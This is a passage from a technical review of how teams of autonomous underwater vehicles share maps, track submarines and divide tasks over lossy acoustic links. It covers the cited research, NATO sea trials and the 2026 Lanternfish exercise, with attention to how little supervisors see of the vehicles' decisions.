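Paull, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-AUV Cooperative SLAM*, start from the pose graph instead of the sonar data. Each vehicle detects objects on the seabed and tracks the last packet that each teammate has confirmed receiving. It builds each new packet from its own measurements since the oldest of those confirmed packets. It leaves out anything it learned from teammates, to avoid double counting.

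The vehicle then removes the poses in between while keeping what they contribute to the rest. If H is the information matrix, M marks the poses to remove, and R marks the current pose and the objects to keep, the reduced matrix is

H_R = H_RR − H_RM H_MM⁻¹ H_MR

This matrix is still too large because it links every object to every other. With ten objects in two dimensions, the matrix and the estimates together contain 299 different numbers. The vehicle replaces the matrix with separate measurements of the current pose and of each object, all relative to the pose at the last confirmed contact. It chooses their uncertainties so that the result is as close as possible to the original without being more certain. That leaves 59 numbers, or 118 bytes at two bytes each, which would fit in two of the example team's packets.

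If a packet is lost, the next one covers the same period again, so the history has no gaps. The packet grows with the number of objects seen since the last confirmed contact, but not with the time elapsed or the size of the team. But the receiver gets only the sender's conclusions, without the measurements behind them, so if the sender has mistaken one rock for another, the receiver cannot detect or undo the mistake.

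The evidence comes from a simulation of two AUVs that knew their starting positions from GPS and measured the distance between them. The vehicles transmitted packets of at most 192 bytes every ten seconds, and half the packets were lost. Over about 13 minutes the position error stayed bounded, but without communication the uncertainty kept growing.

### What has run at sea

All four systems used simulated communication. McConnell and Englot's *Constructing Communication-Constrained Underwater Multi-Robot SLAM Datasets from an Ensemble of Single-Robot Data* describes an established method for building a multi-vehicle test from one robot's runs. The method provides real sonar noise at a modest cost. But the recorded tracks are fixed, so a bad map cannot send a vehicle to the wrong place, as it could on a live mission.

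Live teams have shared much less. *The European Project MORPH* (Kalwa, Tietjen and colleagues) describes trials from 2012 to 2015 that ended at an underwater cliff in the Azores. One vehicle scanned the terrain with sonar and led others that carried cameras close to the bottom. The modems carried ranges, the leader's motion and depth, the angle of the slope, and formation commands. The leader built a three-dimensional map on board to keep the camera vehicles clear of obstacles, but it sent them changes of position, not the map. In the 2014 trial, the team assembled its mosaics of the seafloor after recovering the vehicles' data. A supervisor listening to the acoustic link could have learned that a camera vehicle was changing position, but not what obstacle it was avoiding.

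### Look-alike seabeds

Pier pilings, sand ripples and boulder fields have repeating shapes, so scans of two different pilings can overlap almost perfectly. A good alignment does not prove that the vehicles saw the same place, so *DRACo-SLAM* and its successors check matches against one another, using a method that Mangelson, Dominic and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Pairwise Consistent Measurement Set Maximization for Robust Multi-robot Map Merging*.

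Suppose one match links pose i on vehicle A's track to pose k on B's, and a second links pose j on A's track to pose l on B's. Following the first match from k to i, A's track to j, the second match to l and B's track back to k should lead back to the starting point. The two matches are consistent if

‖zᵢₖ⁻¹ · aᵢⱼ · zⱼₗ · bₗₖ‖ ≤ γ

The z terms are the matches, and a and b are the movements along the two tracks. The double bars denote the size of the remaining mismatch relative to its expected uncertainty, and γ is a fixed threshold. The software tests every pair of matches this way and keeps the largest set in which every pair passes.

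For example, five matches in a marina with piers 20 m apart might put the origin of B's map 118, 120, 121, 140 and 141 m east of A's. The first three agree to within a few metres, and so do the last two, which match a pier to its neighbour by mistake. The method keeps the first three because they are the larger group. If there had been four matches to the wrong pier, it would have kept those instead. Mangelson and colleagues assume that as the vehicles collect more matches, the correct ones will outnumber any group of wrong ones that agree with each other. In 81 simulated data sets, each with 15 true matches among 115 candidates, the method accepted 99.7% of the true matches and 0.1% of the false ones.

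Harbours are harder. At a bridge in the 2026 tests, the check cut one AUV's error from 15.2 to 2.8 m. Those comparisons combined 32 sonar scans at a time. With only three scans, half of the six AUV runs across all the sites failed even with the check. The check can also be too strict. In the harbour, it increased one AUV's error from 4.3 to 5.4 m, probably by rejecting good matches.

Neighbouring matches can also share an alignment error, so they agree with each other even though they are wrong. DRACo-SLAM2 addresses this by checking a match between vehicles A and B against one between A and a third vehicle. In the simulated harbour, this reduced the three vehicles' errors from 1.6–2.4 m to 1.2–1.4 m. *Group-k consistent measurement set maximization via maximum clique over k-uniform hypergraphs* (Forsgren, Kaess and colleagues, 2024) extends the consistency test from pairs to larger groups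 of measurements.

### How one false match bends every map

Suppose A dives after a GPS fix and travels ten legs by dead reckoning, each adding 16 m² to the variance of its position. Its standard deviation is then 12.6 m, although its estimate happens to be correct. It next matches a scene to B's map with a stated standard deviation of 1 m, but the scene is a look-alike 20 m away. An error of 20 m is plausible given A's uncertainty, and because this is the first match between the two maps, the pairwise check has no other match to compare it with.

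The filter rule from the previous section gives K = 160/161, so the end of A's track moves by almost 20 m. The solver spreads the change evenly over the ten legs, which shifts an object mapped from the middle of the track by about 10 m. A third vehicle, C, has correctly matched its map to the end of A's track and has no other reference, so C's whole map moves 20 m without changing shape. B's map barely moves if B has recently surfaced for GPS, but if B has also drifted, the solver divides the error between A and B. A's stated standard deviation at the end of the track falls from 12.6 m to 1 m.

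More true matches would help, but the false one could still distort the map. Olson and Agarwal (2013), in *Inference on Networks of Mixtures for Robust Robot Mapping*, point out that a solver treats an error of ten standard deviations as practically impossible, so it changes the map to make the false match fit. Their method gives each match a second possible explanation, that it is wrong, with a very large variance. The solver uses whichever explanation is more likely and can switch as evidence arrives. They developed the method after mapping a city environment with a team of land robots, where errors remained even though operators had an interface for correcting the joint map by hand.

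Those operators could work on the map itself, but the supervisor of an underwater team may have only a list of contacts and their uncertainties, without the scans or the match that moved the contacts. A sudden shift of 20 m looks the same whether the team has corrected an error or made one. It would help the supervisor tell the two apart if the vehicles sent a few more bytes giving the number of independent matches that link two maps and how far the latest match moved the track.

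A supervisor approves the inspection of a contact at particular coordinates. If the map then shifts, the vehicle may go to those coordinates or to the contact's new ones, which the supervisor has not seen.

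## How several vehicles track a submarine together

A submarine moves, so a team cannot simply correct its map and look again later, as it can with a misplotted mine. The vehicles instead maintain a track, an estimate of the submarine's position and motion that they update as detections arrive. They use the track to decide where to listen from next, often relying on messages that are a minute old.

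### Bearings and echoes

A passive sonar listens through an array of hydrophones (underwater microphones). Each bearing it measures puts the target somewhere along a line. The sideways error grows with distance, so a bearing error of 2 degrees amounts to 17 m at 500 m and 175 m at 5 km.

A single vehicle can't work out a target's distance from bearings alone, however many it takes, if both hold a constant course and speed. Suppose an AUV travels east at 1 m/s. One possible target starts 1 km north of it and moves east at 3 m/s. Another starts 2 km north and moves east at 5 m/s. The second target is always twice as far from the AUV as the first, in the same direction, so the two produce identical bearings.

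The AUV can tell the two targets apart by turning. If it reverses course after 250 seconds, the bearing 100 seconds later is 42 degrees for the nearer target and 39 degrees for the farther one. That difference is small compared with typical errors, so the AUV may need several long turns. If the target turns as well, the AUV can misread the result. Tiranti, Wanderlingh and colleagues point out in *A distributed motion planning approach to cooperative underwater acoustic source tracking* that such manoeuvres take time and energy.

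Two vehicles can find the target at once, where their lines cross, but the accuracy depends on the angle between the lines. If each line has a sideways standard deviation of 25 m, then in the worst direction the position has a standard deviation of

25 / √(1 − cos φ) m

where φ is the crossing angle, up to 90 degrees. This gives 25 m at 90 degrees, 68 m at 30 degrees and about 200 m at 10 degrees. If the target is in line with both vehicles, the lines coincide and the distance is again unknown.

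Crossing lines can also produce false targets. If two vehicles each hear two submarines, their four bearing lines may cross in four places, but only two of those crossings mark submarines. A bearing from a third vehicle usually shows which two.

An active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for echoes, so it can find a silent target. In multistatic sonar, one source transmits and several receivers in other places listen. A receiver that knows when the pulse left can calculate the total distance S from the source to the target and on to itself. All the points with the same total lie on an ellipse, and the direction of the echo picks out one of them. The distance from the receiver to the target is

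r = (S² − D²) / (2(S − D cos θ))

where D is the distance between the source and the receiver, and θ is the angle at the receiver between the source and the target. If the source is 3 km away, the echo arrives four seconds after the pulse left, and θ is 90 degrees, then S is 6 km and the target is 2.25 km from the receiver.

The pulse reveals the source's position, but the receivers stay silent except for their modems. A hull that reflects little sound back toward the source may reflect more toward a receiver on another side. But every receiver relies on the same reported source position, so an error in that position affects all their estimates.

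### From one detection to new positions

Suppose vehicle A in the example team of four picks up a faint machinery hum. Its software records a detection wherever the sound level in a given direction and frequency band exceeds the background by a set threshold. A lower threshold allows it to detect quieter submarines but also produces more false detections. If the software checks 10,000 combinations of direction and band every ten seconds, and noise alone exceeds the threshold once in 10,000 checks, A records an average of six false detections a minute.

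A then decides whether the detection belongs to a track it already has. Suppose one track predicts a bearing of 40 degrees with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and the measured bearing is 46 degrees with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees, so the measurement is 1.2 standard deviations from the prediction. A common rule is to accept any measurement within three standard deviations, which here means 15 degrees either way. If no track fits, A starts a tentative one and confirms it only after further detections, such as three in five attempts.

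Vehicle A waits up to a minute for its time slot, then broadcasts the bearing, which each of the other vehicles has an even chance of decoding. Suppose vehicle B decodes it 40 seconds after A took the measurement. A submarine at 5 m/s has moved 200 m in that time, so B must compare the bearing with where its own track put the target 40 seconds ago. B then corrects the track with the same kind of filter update that vehicles use for navigation, and projects the corrected track forward to the present.

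Finally, A and B move to improve the angle between their lines. The submarine is more than three times as fast as they are, so they have to get ahead of it on its expected course or leave the tracking to vehicles already there. Both may have turned before the gateway decodes any report of the detection.

### Sending measurements or finished estimates

Vehicle A could have sent its whole track instead of the bearing. Tiranti and colleagues call sending bearings "share and estimate" and sending tracks "estimate and share".

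A bearing report takes about ten bytes: four for the vehicle's position, two each for the time and the bearing, and one each for the uncertainty and the signal strength. A track takes about 30 bytes because it contains the target's position and velocity (four numbers), their covariance (ten different numbers) and the time. In the example team, the status message leaves 36 bytes in a packet, enough for three bearing reports or one track.

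However, a track can summarize any number of bearings. A sensor that takes a bearing every two seconds, as in Tiranti and colleagues' simulations, produces 300 bytes of reports a minute, more than eight times the space available, so a vehicle that sends bearings has to select or average them. Tracks also tolerate packet loss better, because the next track includes the information in the lost one, whereas a lost bearing is gone unless the vehicle repeats it.

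| | Measurements | Finished estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the example | 10 bytes per bearing | 30 bytes per track |
| After a lost packet | The sender must repeat the data | The next track includes the data |
| Double counting | The receiver can recognize a repeat by its sender and time | The receiver cannot tell which data two tracks have in common |
| Later checking | An investigator can repeat the fusion without a suspect sensor | An investigator cannot separate the contributions |

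Tracks can share errors even if the vehicles have never exchanged data. If A and B both assume that the submarine is holding its course when it turns, both tracks go wrong in the same direction. Covariance intersection keeps the combined estimate from becoming overconfident but makes it somewhat less precise.

Measurements are a much more useful record for supervisors than the fused track. If vehicle A's compass turns out to have been wrong by 10 degrees, a supervisor who has the bearings can correct or remove A's and recalculate the track, which isn't possible from the fused track alone. Even with the bearings, nobody at the surface can listen to what the software identified as a submarine, because the sound itself stays aboard the vehicle.

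The type of sonar also affects whether vehicles should share measurements or tracks. A vehicle with only its own passive bearings can't usefully estimate the target's distance until it has manoeuvred, which is why Tiranti and colleagues chose to share measurements. A multistatic receiver gets a position from each echo, so it can build a sensible track alone, and sending that track is a reasonable way to save bytes.

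### NATO's trials at sea

NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, has spent years developing a multistatic network of uncrewed vehicles for anti-submarine warfare. Before October 2017, it usually tested with naval units on the margins of their exercises. *Interoperability Among Unmanned Maritime Vehicles* (Costanzi, Fenucci and colleagues, 2020) reports that CMRE had its first dedicated period with NATO's standing forces that month. The trial, ASW-ODC17, took place off La Spezia with almost 20 crewed and uncrewed nodes.

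One sound source was on a buoy, and the research ship *Alliance* towed another. *Alliance* and two AUVs, Groucho and Harpo, towed hydrophone arrays to receive the echoes. Moored buoys and Wave Gliders (surface craft that use wave motion to propel themselves) served as gateways. An Italian research vessel towed the target, an echo repeater, which records the sonar pulse and plays it back with a chosen delay and strength. This makes the test repeatable, but easier than finding a submarine that is trying to hide.

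The people aboard *Alliance*, the command centre, could communicate with the network in real time by relaying messages through several nodes, while the ship stayed well away from the patrolled area. They saw the AUVs' positions on a display. Costanzi and colleagues consider centralized monitoring of such a network unfeasible, and the vehicles allocated tasks through auctions between neighbouring nodes rather than waiting for *Alliance* to assign each one. The display could therefore show where an AUV was without showing which task it had just taken on or why.

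The operators had closer control of another AUV, the Folaga WAVE, which measured the speed of sound for the network's planning software. They could add, start, halt or end its tasks by acoustic modem or Wi-Fi, whereas the operator of the Utah fleet could only abort. The vehicle made four dives to 12 m and sent its measurements back acoustically in real time, though a strong current carried it 30 to 40 m from each diving point.

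These results show that vehicles with different modems and software can work in one network during a naval exercise. Costanzi and colleagues do not report how accurately the network tracked the target, how often it raised false alarms, or how long a detection took to reach *Alliance*. They expect supervisors to become gradually less involved as trust grows, eventually taking part only for limited periods. Anyone judging whether that trust is justified would need the unreported figures.

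CMRE followed this in 2018 with LCAS18, a trial of cooperation between the AUVs that act as sonar receivers. At REPMUS in 2022, it tested passive tracking by fusing data from two seabed nodes and two AUVs. The seabed nodes' positions do not drift, and the AUVs can move to improve the angles at which bearings cross. Without a sound source, the network is harder to detect, but it can only track a target that makes enough noise.

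### A planner for the vehicles' positions

Vehicles that spread out for better bearings can lose contact with each other, and vehicles that stay together get poor crossing angles. Tiranti and colleagues' planner, published online in 2025, weighs these aims against each other. At each future step, it gives a possible position a cost of roughly

α/σ₁ + (1 − α)d/d* + γ/σ₂

and adds a final term for how far the vehicle ends up from its desired distance to the target. The vehicle looks for the route with the lowest total.

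The first term penalizes poor geometry. With two vehicles, σ₁ is √(1 − cos φ), the quantity that determined the accuracy of crossed bearings above, so before weighting the term is 1 when the lines cross at right angles and 8.1 when they cross at 10 degrees. The second term divides the distance to the target, d, by the desired distance, d*, because bearing errors cause larger position errors from farther away. In the third, σ₂ measures how well the expected acoustic links connect the team. If the team splits into groups with no links between them, σ₂ falls to zero and the cost becomes infinite.

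An operator can set the weights α and γ before the mission. When Tiranti and colleagues raised γ from 0.3 to 0.8 in one simulation, the vehicles kept an almost fixed formation. They stayed better connected but did not reach the best geometry. A supervisor who wants more dependable reports may have to accept a less accurate track.

The vehicles decide one after another, in the order of their TDMA slots:

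1. The first vehicle chooses a route for the next five steps, using the others' previous plans, and broadcasts it.
2. The second does the same, using the first vehicle's new plan and the third's old one.
3. The third uses both new plans.
4. If a plan fails to arrive, the receiver uses what remains of the last one it decoded and adds a default move at the end.

Planning in turn greatly reduces computing. With nine heading changes and three speeds, a vehicle has 27 choices at each step and about 14 million possible routes over five steps. Three vehicles planning in turn have about 43 million routes to consider in total, compared with about 3 × 10²¹ combinations if one computer plans for all three at once. The software also discards many routes without evaluating them fully. Because the target's motion is uncertain, it tests each route against several plausible target tracks.

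Tiranti and colleagues simulated three AUVs with modems that sent 120 bits per second and lost 35% of packets. Each vehicle had a 14-second slot for sending messages and chose a new plan every 130 seconds, which left time for about three rounds of messages. Bearing errors were up to 6.5 degrees, enough to shift a bearing line by 57 m at the desired distance of 500 m. The table gives the average tracking error over ten runs of each scenario.

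| Scenario | Target's nominal speed | One central planner | Tiranti and colleagues' planner | Vehicles that assume the others' plans | Particle swarm optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m/s | 7.8 m | 10.4 m | 11.6 m | 10.5 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m/s | 13.2 m | 13.4 m | 25.0 m | 33.7 m |
| 3 | 0.15 m/s | 13.2 m | 14.4 m | 28.3 m | 41.9 m |
| 4 | 0.35 m/s | 15.0 m | 22.9 m | 24.1 m | 59.2 m |
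| 5 | 0.35 m/s | 10.5 m | 14.7 m | 20.5 m | 37.9 m |

The central planner is a benchmark that would not work over real acoustic links. The most useful comparison is with vehicles that plan separately and assume that their teammates will act optimally. Compared with these, vehicles that exchanged plans had roughly half the error in scenarios 2 and 3, but exchanging plans made little difference in 1 and 4. The standard deviations were about as large as the average errors. The central planner's results, including the standard deviations, are identical for scenarios 2 and 3 even though the targets and noise levels differ, which may be a copying error.

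In a separate test, one of the three AUVs failed after 750 seconds. The other two had trouble finding a good arrangement at first, but then settled into one.

All this evidence comes from simulation, and the targets were slow. The fastest had a nominal speed of 0.5 m/s, a quarter of the AUVs' top speed, so the AUVs could choose their positions around it. A submarine at 5 m/s would outrun them. The simulations also used a model of sound in deep water, without the echoes from the surface and seabed that interfere with shallow-water links. Each simulation had only one target, and Tiranti and colleagues assume that every vehicle can measure the target's bearing, so the vehicles never had to work out which target a sound came from.

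The exchanged plans could help a supervisor, because a gateway that decoded one could show almost 11 minutes of the vehicle's planned route (five steps of 130 seconds). But the vehicle replans after the first step, so it might never follow most of the displayed route.

### Lanternfish 2026

The fastest reported delivery of tracks to an operator comes from Lanternfish, a six-week exercise that the US, British and Australian navies held in 2026. Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test next-gen underwater surveillance tech* (2026) says the exercise was meant to improve how the three countries detect and respond to underwater threats. Twenty-six industry partners took part with about 50 technologies, according to Navy Leaders' *Ultra Maritime Showcases Counter-UUV Tech To AUKUS Allies*.

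Two of those companies, Anduril and Ultra Maritime, combined a seabed node called Seabed Sentry with a passive array called Sea Spear. According to an Anduril release carried by Seapower Magazine's *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), the array detected an AUV playing the intruder as it passed through a channel, the node sent the track to Anduril's Lattice software, and Lattice passed it to the US Navy's command system. An operator saw the track on a screen "seconds later", without anyone relaying it by hand. Anduril says this happened repeatedly.

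In their releases, published in Naval News' *Ultra Maritime, Anduril Track UUV Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise*, neither company names the link that carried the tracks out of the water. Anduril's Seabed Sentry nodes have no cable to shore. When Anduril unveiled the system, Ultra Maritime's president, Carlo Zaffanella, said a node would process the sound itself and acoustically transmit only "a track or a detect" to another node, a vessel or a relay (Trevithick, 2025, *Submarine Surveillance System That's Rapidly Deployable, Unpredictable Unveiled By Anduril*). He was describing the design, and the exercise may have used a different arrangement.

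An acoustic link could be fast enough. Costanzi and colleagues give the default rate of JANUS, NATO's standard for underwater acoustic messages, as 80 bits per second. At that rate, a 30-byte track takes three seconds to send, ignoring packet overhead, and another second to travel 1.5 km. Radio or a network connection can carry it the rest of the way almost instantly. The delay in the example team comes mostly from waiting for a slot and resending lost packets, so a node with a nearby gateway and a free channel could avoid most of it.

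Lanternfish is weak evidence about how quickly a team of AUVs could report a submarine, because the sensor was fixed to the seabed and the AUVs were the targets. Ultra Maritime says Sea Spear "consistently detected, tracked and classified" medium and large vehicles, but the companies' releases do not give the number of attempts, distances, false alarms or measured delays.

Ultra Maritime also reports that at the exercise it used Sea Spear with an active sonobuoy (a small floating sonar) to detect vehicles passively and then locate them actively. Zaffanella had earlier said that the array could listen for echoes of a sonobuoy's pulses, a technique called multistatic sonar. The company's account does not make clear whether the array did so or the sonobuoy located the vehicles by itself.

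Even when a track arrives within seconds, the operator sees the software's conclusion without the sound it was based on. Faster delivery reduces the part of the supervision gap caused by delay, but when an operator is asked to approve an engagement, it does not help them judge whether the software has classified the target correctly.

### How a false track gains support

Suppose A's tentative track comes from noise, and A broadcasts it. B has detected nothing, but it adds the track to its list and starts looking for detections that fit. Like A, B records six false detections a minute in random directions. If it accepts any bearing within 15 degrees of the prediction, each false detection has a one-in-twelve chance of fitting. The chance that at least one fits is 41% in the first minute and 93% within five minutes, so B will probably report that it has detected the target too.

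C hears from both A and B. Suppose the vehicles initially give a track like this a 10% chance of being a submarine, and treat each vehicle's report as five times more likely if the track is a submarine than if it isn't. The table shows what happens if C counts every report as independent.

| Vehicles reporting the track | Calculated chance that it is a submarine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 74% |
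| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 99% |

If the later reports only repeat A's, the chance should stay at 36%. B's matching noise adds some evidence, but much less than the table assumes, because B was looking for a match and was likely to find one whether or not a target was there. Covariance intersection prevents false precision about a target's position, but it does not prevent false confidence that the target exists.

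Reports of hearing nothing could correct the mistake, but vehicles with little communication capacity seldom send them. If C and D listen in the right direction and detect no submarine, the team may never count that as evidence. The supervisor then sees two vehicles supporting the track and none contradicting it.

Some false tracks come from real objects that every vehicle detects. A wreck, for example, reflects sonar pulses to every receiver, and the vehicles can correctly agree on its position. They would normally dismiss it because it doesn't move. But if an unmeasured current carries the whole team north at 0.1 m/s, the wreck appears to move south at the same speed. Adding vehicles would not reveal the mistake if they had the same error.

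The false track also changes where the vehicles go. A planner like Tiranti and colleagues' would arrange them around the supposed target at good crossing angles, leaving other water unwatched. On the supervisor's display, this looks the same as a team that has found a submarine. One extra bit per vehicle could show whether it had detected the target before hearing about it from a teammate. In this example, only A's bit would be set, even after other vehicles had joined in.

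Removing the track is harder than creating it. If A detects its mistake and broadcasts a deletion, the chance that all three other AUVs decode it is one in eight. Any vehicle that misses the message can broadcast the track again, and A may accept it as a new report from a teammate. To prevent this, the vehicles have to store the identification numbers of deleted tracks and repeat the deletion until every vehicle has confirmed it. The same applies when the supervisor rejects a track, except that the order must first get through from the gateway.

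## How a team divides its tasks

Once a team has accepted a mine contact or a submarine track, real or not, one of the vehicles has to investigate it. Many teams choose the vehicle by auction. Each vehicle bids its estimate of the effort the task would take, usually measured in travel time, and the lowest bid wins. Auctions suit acoustic links because a bid fits into a byte or two, while a central planner would need every vehicle's position, battery level and current plan.

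### One round of an auction

One vehicle announces a task, the others bid, and the announcer awards the task to the lowest bidder, which carries it out. If the winner fails, or if another vehicle could now bid lower, the team auctions the task again.

Suppose the four AUVs in the example team have to search two areas, and each can take only one. Vehicle A acts as auctioneer.

| Vehicle | Travel time to west area | Travel time to east area |
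|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |
| B | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| C | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| D | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |

A announces both areas in its time slot, and B, C and D bid in theirs. In its next packet, a minute after the announcement, A awards the west area to B and the east area to C, which gives the lowest possible total of 13 minutes. For this to work, B and C must both decode the announcement, A must decode both their bids, and B and C must both decode the award. If half of all packets are lost and none are repeated, the chance of this is one in 64.

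Now suppose only the award is lost. If the vehicles stay put until they hear an award, and B misses A's packet, no vehicle searches the west area, even though A has recorded B as its searcher. A designer could avoid this by having any vehicle that hears no award take the area that is easiest for it to search. B would then go west anyway. But if D misses the packet instead, it heads for the east area, where C is already going.

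If the gateway decoded the award, the supervisor's display shows B in the west and C in the east in all of these cases. Repeating the award raises the chance that both B and C have decoded it from 25% after one broadcast to 77% after three.

### Auctions that repeat

A team can also repeat the whole auction periodically throughout the mission. *A market-based task allocation framework for autonomous underwater surveillance networks* (Ferri, Munafò and colleagues, 2017) describes a CMRE scheme that does this, assigning the vehicles to tasks one after another. Any vehicle that plans to carry out a task runs the auction for it, so the team has no permanent auctioneer.

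Later auctions can repair earlier errors. In the example, a later auction would offer the unsearched west area again, and D would receive a lower bid from C for the east area and turn back. Ferri and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations of anti-submarine warfare in which a team of AUVs had to monitor areas of different sizes. CMRE's vehicles also used auctions in the October 2017 sea trial off La Spezia. The drawback for a supervisor is that each new auction can replace the allocation on the display.

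A simulated mine search shows in more detail how lost messages affect an auction. In *Empirical Evaluation of Auction-Based Coordination of AUVs*, Sariel, Balch and Stack ran an auction framework called DEMiR-CF on a US Navy simulator. Three AUVs with side-scan sonar searched a square area by visiting 121 waypoints. Two seabed crawlers used cameras to identify the mine-like objects the AUVs found.

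Auctioning every waypoint would take too many messages, so the AUVs auctioned regions:

1. For each unvisited waypoint, an AUV takes its own distance and subtracts that of its nearest teammate, using the latest positions it has received.
2. It sorts the waypoints by the result and cuts the list into roughly equal regions, one for each AUV that it thinks is still working.
3. It announces the region that suits it best, using a single point to represent it. The AUV closest to that point wins, and the lower identification number breaks a tie.
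4. The winner visits the waypoints in its region and broadcasts the location of each mine-like object. The crawlers hold their own auctions for these objects.

The AUVs may have different information about one another's positions, so their regions can overlap or leave gaps. In one run, an AUV failed and the other two divided its waypoints, but one waypoint fell outside both new regions. One of the AUVs later detected that this waypoint was still unvisited and added it to its route.

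Sariel, Balch and Erdogan (2008), in *Naval Mine Countermeasure Missions*, call such repairs "Plan B" precautions. Vehicles periodically broadcast which tasks they have finished, which they are working on, and when those should be done. Teammates treat any message from a vehicle as evidence that it is still running. If a working vehicle falls silent, they may wrongly treat it as failed and repeat its work. Sariel and colleagues accept this duplication because it helps complete the mission.

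The table shows the averages over ten runs at each rate of message loss. Times are in the simulator's units.

| Messages lost | Time to visit all waypoints | Time to identify all mines | Visits per waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,349 | 2,853 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 3,683 | 3,228 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 4,909 | 4,205 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 5,141 | 5,021 | 1.09 |
| All | 6,304 | Not completed | 3.00 |

The team finished the mission even when it lost three in four messages. At the example team's loss rate of 50%, the search took 47% longer. The AUVs rarely visited a waypoint twice, so the delay probably came from a poorer division of the area. With no communication, each AUV searched the whole area, and the crawlers identified only the 12.8% of mines they happened to come across.

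The crawlers' rule for finishing a task is a weak point. If a crawler's camera shows no mine within a time limit, it marks the object as a false alarm and reports the task to the team as complete. The cameras had a range of only 20 feet (6 m). If its position error were larger than that, a crawler could search the wrong patch of seabed and mark a real mine as a false alarm, and the supervisor would see the task listed as complete.

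### Bundles of tasks

The consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, does without an auctioneer. A consensus algorithm is a rule by which vehicles repeatedly adjust their values toward those of their neighbours until they agree. In CBBA, the vehicles have to agree on the winning bid for each task, and a bid is the score that a vehicle expects to gain, so the highest wins. The algorithm alternates between two phases:

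1. Each vehicle builds a bundle, an ordered list of tasks it plans to do. It repeatedly adds the task that would increase its score most, provided its bid beats the best one it has on record, until the bundle is full or no such task remains.
2. Each vehicle sends its neighbours a list of the highest bid it knows of for each task, who made it, and how recent its information is. A vehicle that finds it has been outbid drops the task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated their scores on the assumption that it would do the lost one. It then rebuilds its bundle.

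In the two-area example, suppose the score is 20 minus the travel time and each bundle has room for one task. A and B first choose the west area, with bids of 10 and 14, while C and D choose the east area, with bids of 13 and 9. A drops the west area when it receives B's higher bid, and D drops the east area when it receives C's. The result is the same as in the auction, but it doesn't depend on an award message that could be lost. D keeps heading east until it receives C's bid, either from C or from any teammate that has already recorded it.

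Choi and colleagues proved that the vehicles will settle on at most one winner per task under two main conditions. The first is that taking on one task never makes another more valuable to the same vehicle. Rewards that shrink with delay meet this condition, because each extra task can only make the vehicle later for the others. Scores based on extra travel may violate it, because a vehicle on its way to one mine contact can inspect a neighbouring contact with almost no detour. The second condition is that bids keep reaching the whole team, directly or through teammates.

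Vehicles can agree on a winner without sharing the same picture of the world, because they compare only bids. But a good allocation depends on accurate scores. If the scores are right, the total is at least half of the best possible. Suppose vehicle A would score 10 in the first area and 9 in the second, vehicle B would score 9 and 0, and each can take only one area. A outbids B for the first area and B is left with the second, for a total of 10, although the opposite arrangement would score 18. Results are usually much better than this. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) cites tests in which CBBA achieved at least 93% of the best score.

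The original algorithm needs all vehicles to exchange lists in synchronized rounds. In practice, Johnson and colleagues explain, vehicles sit idle if the rounds are too long, and some miss the rounds if they are too short. If every vehicle waits for all the others, one lost connection can stop the team.

Their asynchronous version lets each vehicle build its bundle and process messages on its own schedule. Each bid includes the time it was made. The receiver uses a table of rules to decide whether to adopt the incoming information, keep its own or clear the entry, and whether to pass anything on. Vehicles can therefore handle messages that arrive out of order. A vehicle treats its bundle as settled once it has received nothing relevant for a set interval.

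In one test with eight vehicles and 35 tasks, the team exchanged 956 messages, most of them within about a tenth of a second. At one message per 12-second acoustic slot, the same exchange would take more than three hours. A single new task generated about 50 messages, which would take about ten minutes. Packing several bids into each message would shorten these times. If each entry takes five bytes (one for the winner, two for the bid and two for its time), the 36 bytes left in the example team's packet can hold seven entries.

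The quiet interval is also less reliable under water, where silence may mean only that messages have been lost. *Dynamic Task Allocation for Multiple AUVs Under Weak Underwater Acoustic Communication* (2026) tests this in simulation. Four AUVs divided 12 known tasks, and later three new ones, in an area measuring 2 km by 2 km. In the most severe setting, the modems had a range of 200 m, and the team was split into disconnected groups for more than half the mission.

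In 95% of the severe runs, the vehicles' lists stopped changing while the vehicles still disagreed about a winner or while fewer than three of the four were connected. The researchers call this false convergence. The vehicles eventually completed every task, but they made about three duplicate attempts per run.

The researchers added a local fallback in which vehicles approaching the same task broadcast their distances to it, and the nearest one keeps the task. According to the paper's abstract, this significantly reduces conflicts, but it made no difference in the severe setting, where all three versions of the algorithm averaged 2.2 conflicts. Vehicles seldom came close enough to each other to negotiate.

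Slow sound did much less harm than broken links. When the researchers slowed sound tenfold, with most of the network connected, agreement took 38 seconds instead of 4 but still needed about 11 rounds. These times exclude the wait for TDMA slots. At one round a minute, the example team would need 11 minutes even if it lost no packets.

When no messages arrive, vehicles can also predict what their teammates are doing. *The Design and Implementation of A Multi-Agent Architecture to Increase Coordination Efficiency* (Sotzing, 2009) describes a system that combines simple broadcasts with such predictions, so that a vehicle can choose its next goal without hearing from the others first. Sotzing tested the system in simulated mine searches and pipeline tracking, then in the water with AUVs of different types. A supervisor's display could run the same predictions, but they would be wrong whenever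 a vehicle had changed its plan for a reason it had not yet reported.

### Standard messages in NATO's mine-search trials

Vehicles from different navies can divide tasks only if they describe those tasks in the same way. The Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer (CATL), a draft NATO standard, defines types of task, such as mine clearance or mine identification, and a minimal language for sharing tasks and reporting progress (Pailhas, Furfaro and colleagues, 2023, *Fully Automated MCM Missions with Heterogeneous Autonomous Assets During REP(MUS)22 and DYMS22*). A central planner can assign tasks through CATL, or vehicles can choose unallocated ones for themselves. The standard includes compact encodings for poor links.

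Institutes from ten countries have worked with CMRE on CATL experiments, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of CATL, the Collaborative Autonomy Tasking Layer* (2023). The experiments covered mine search, anti-submarine warfare and submarine rescue.

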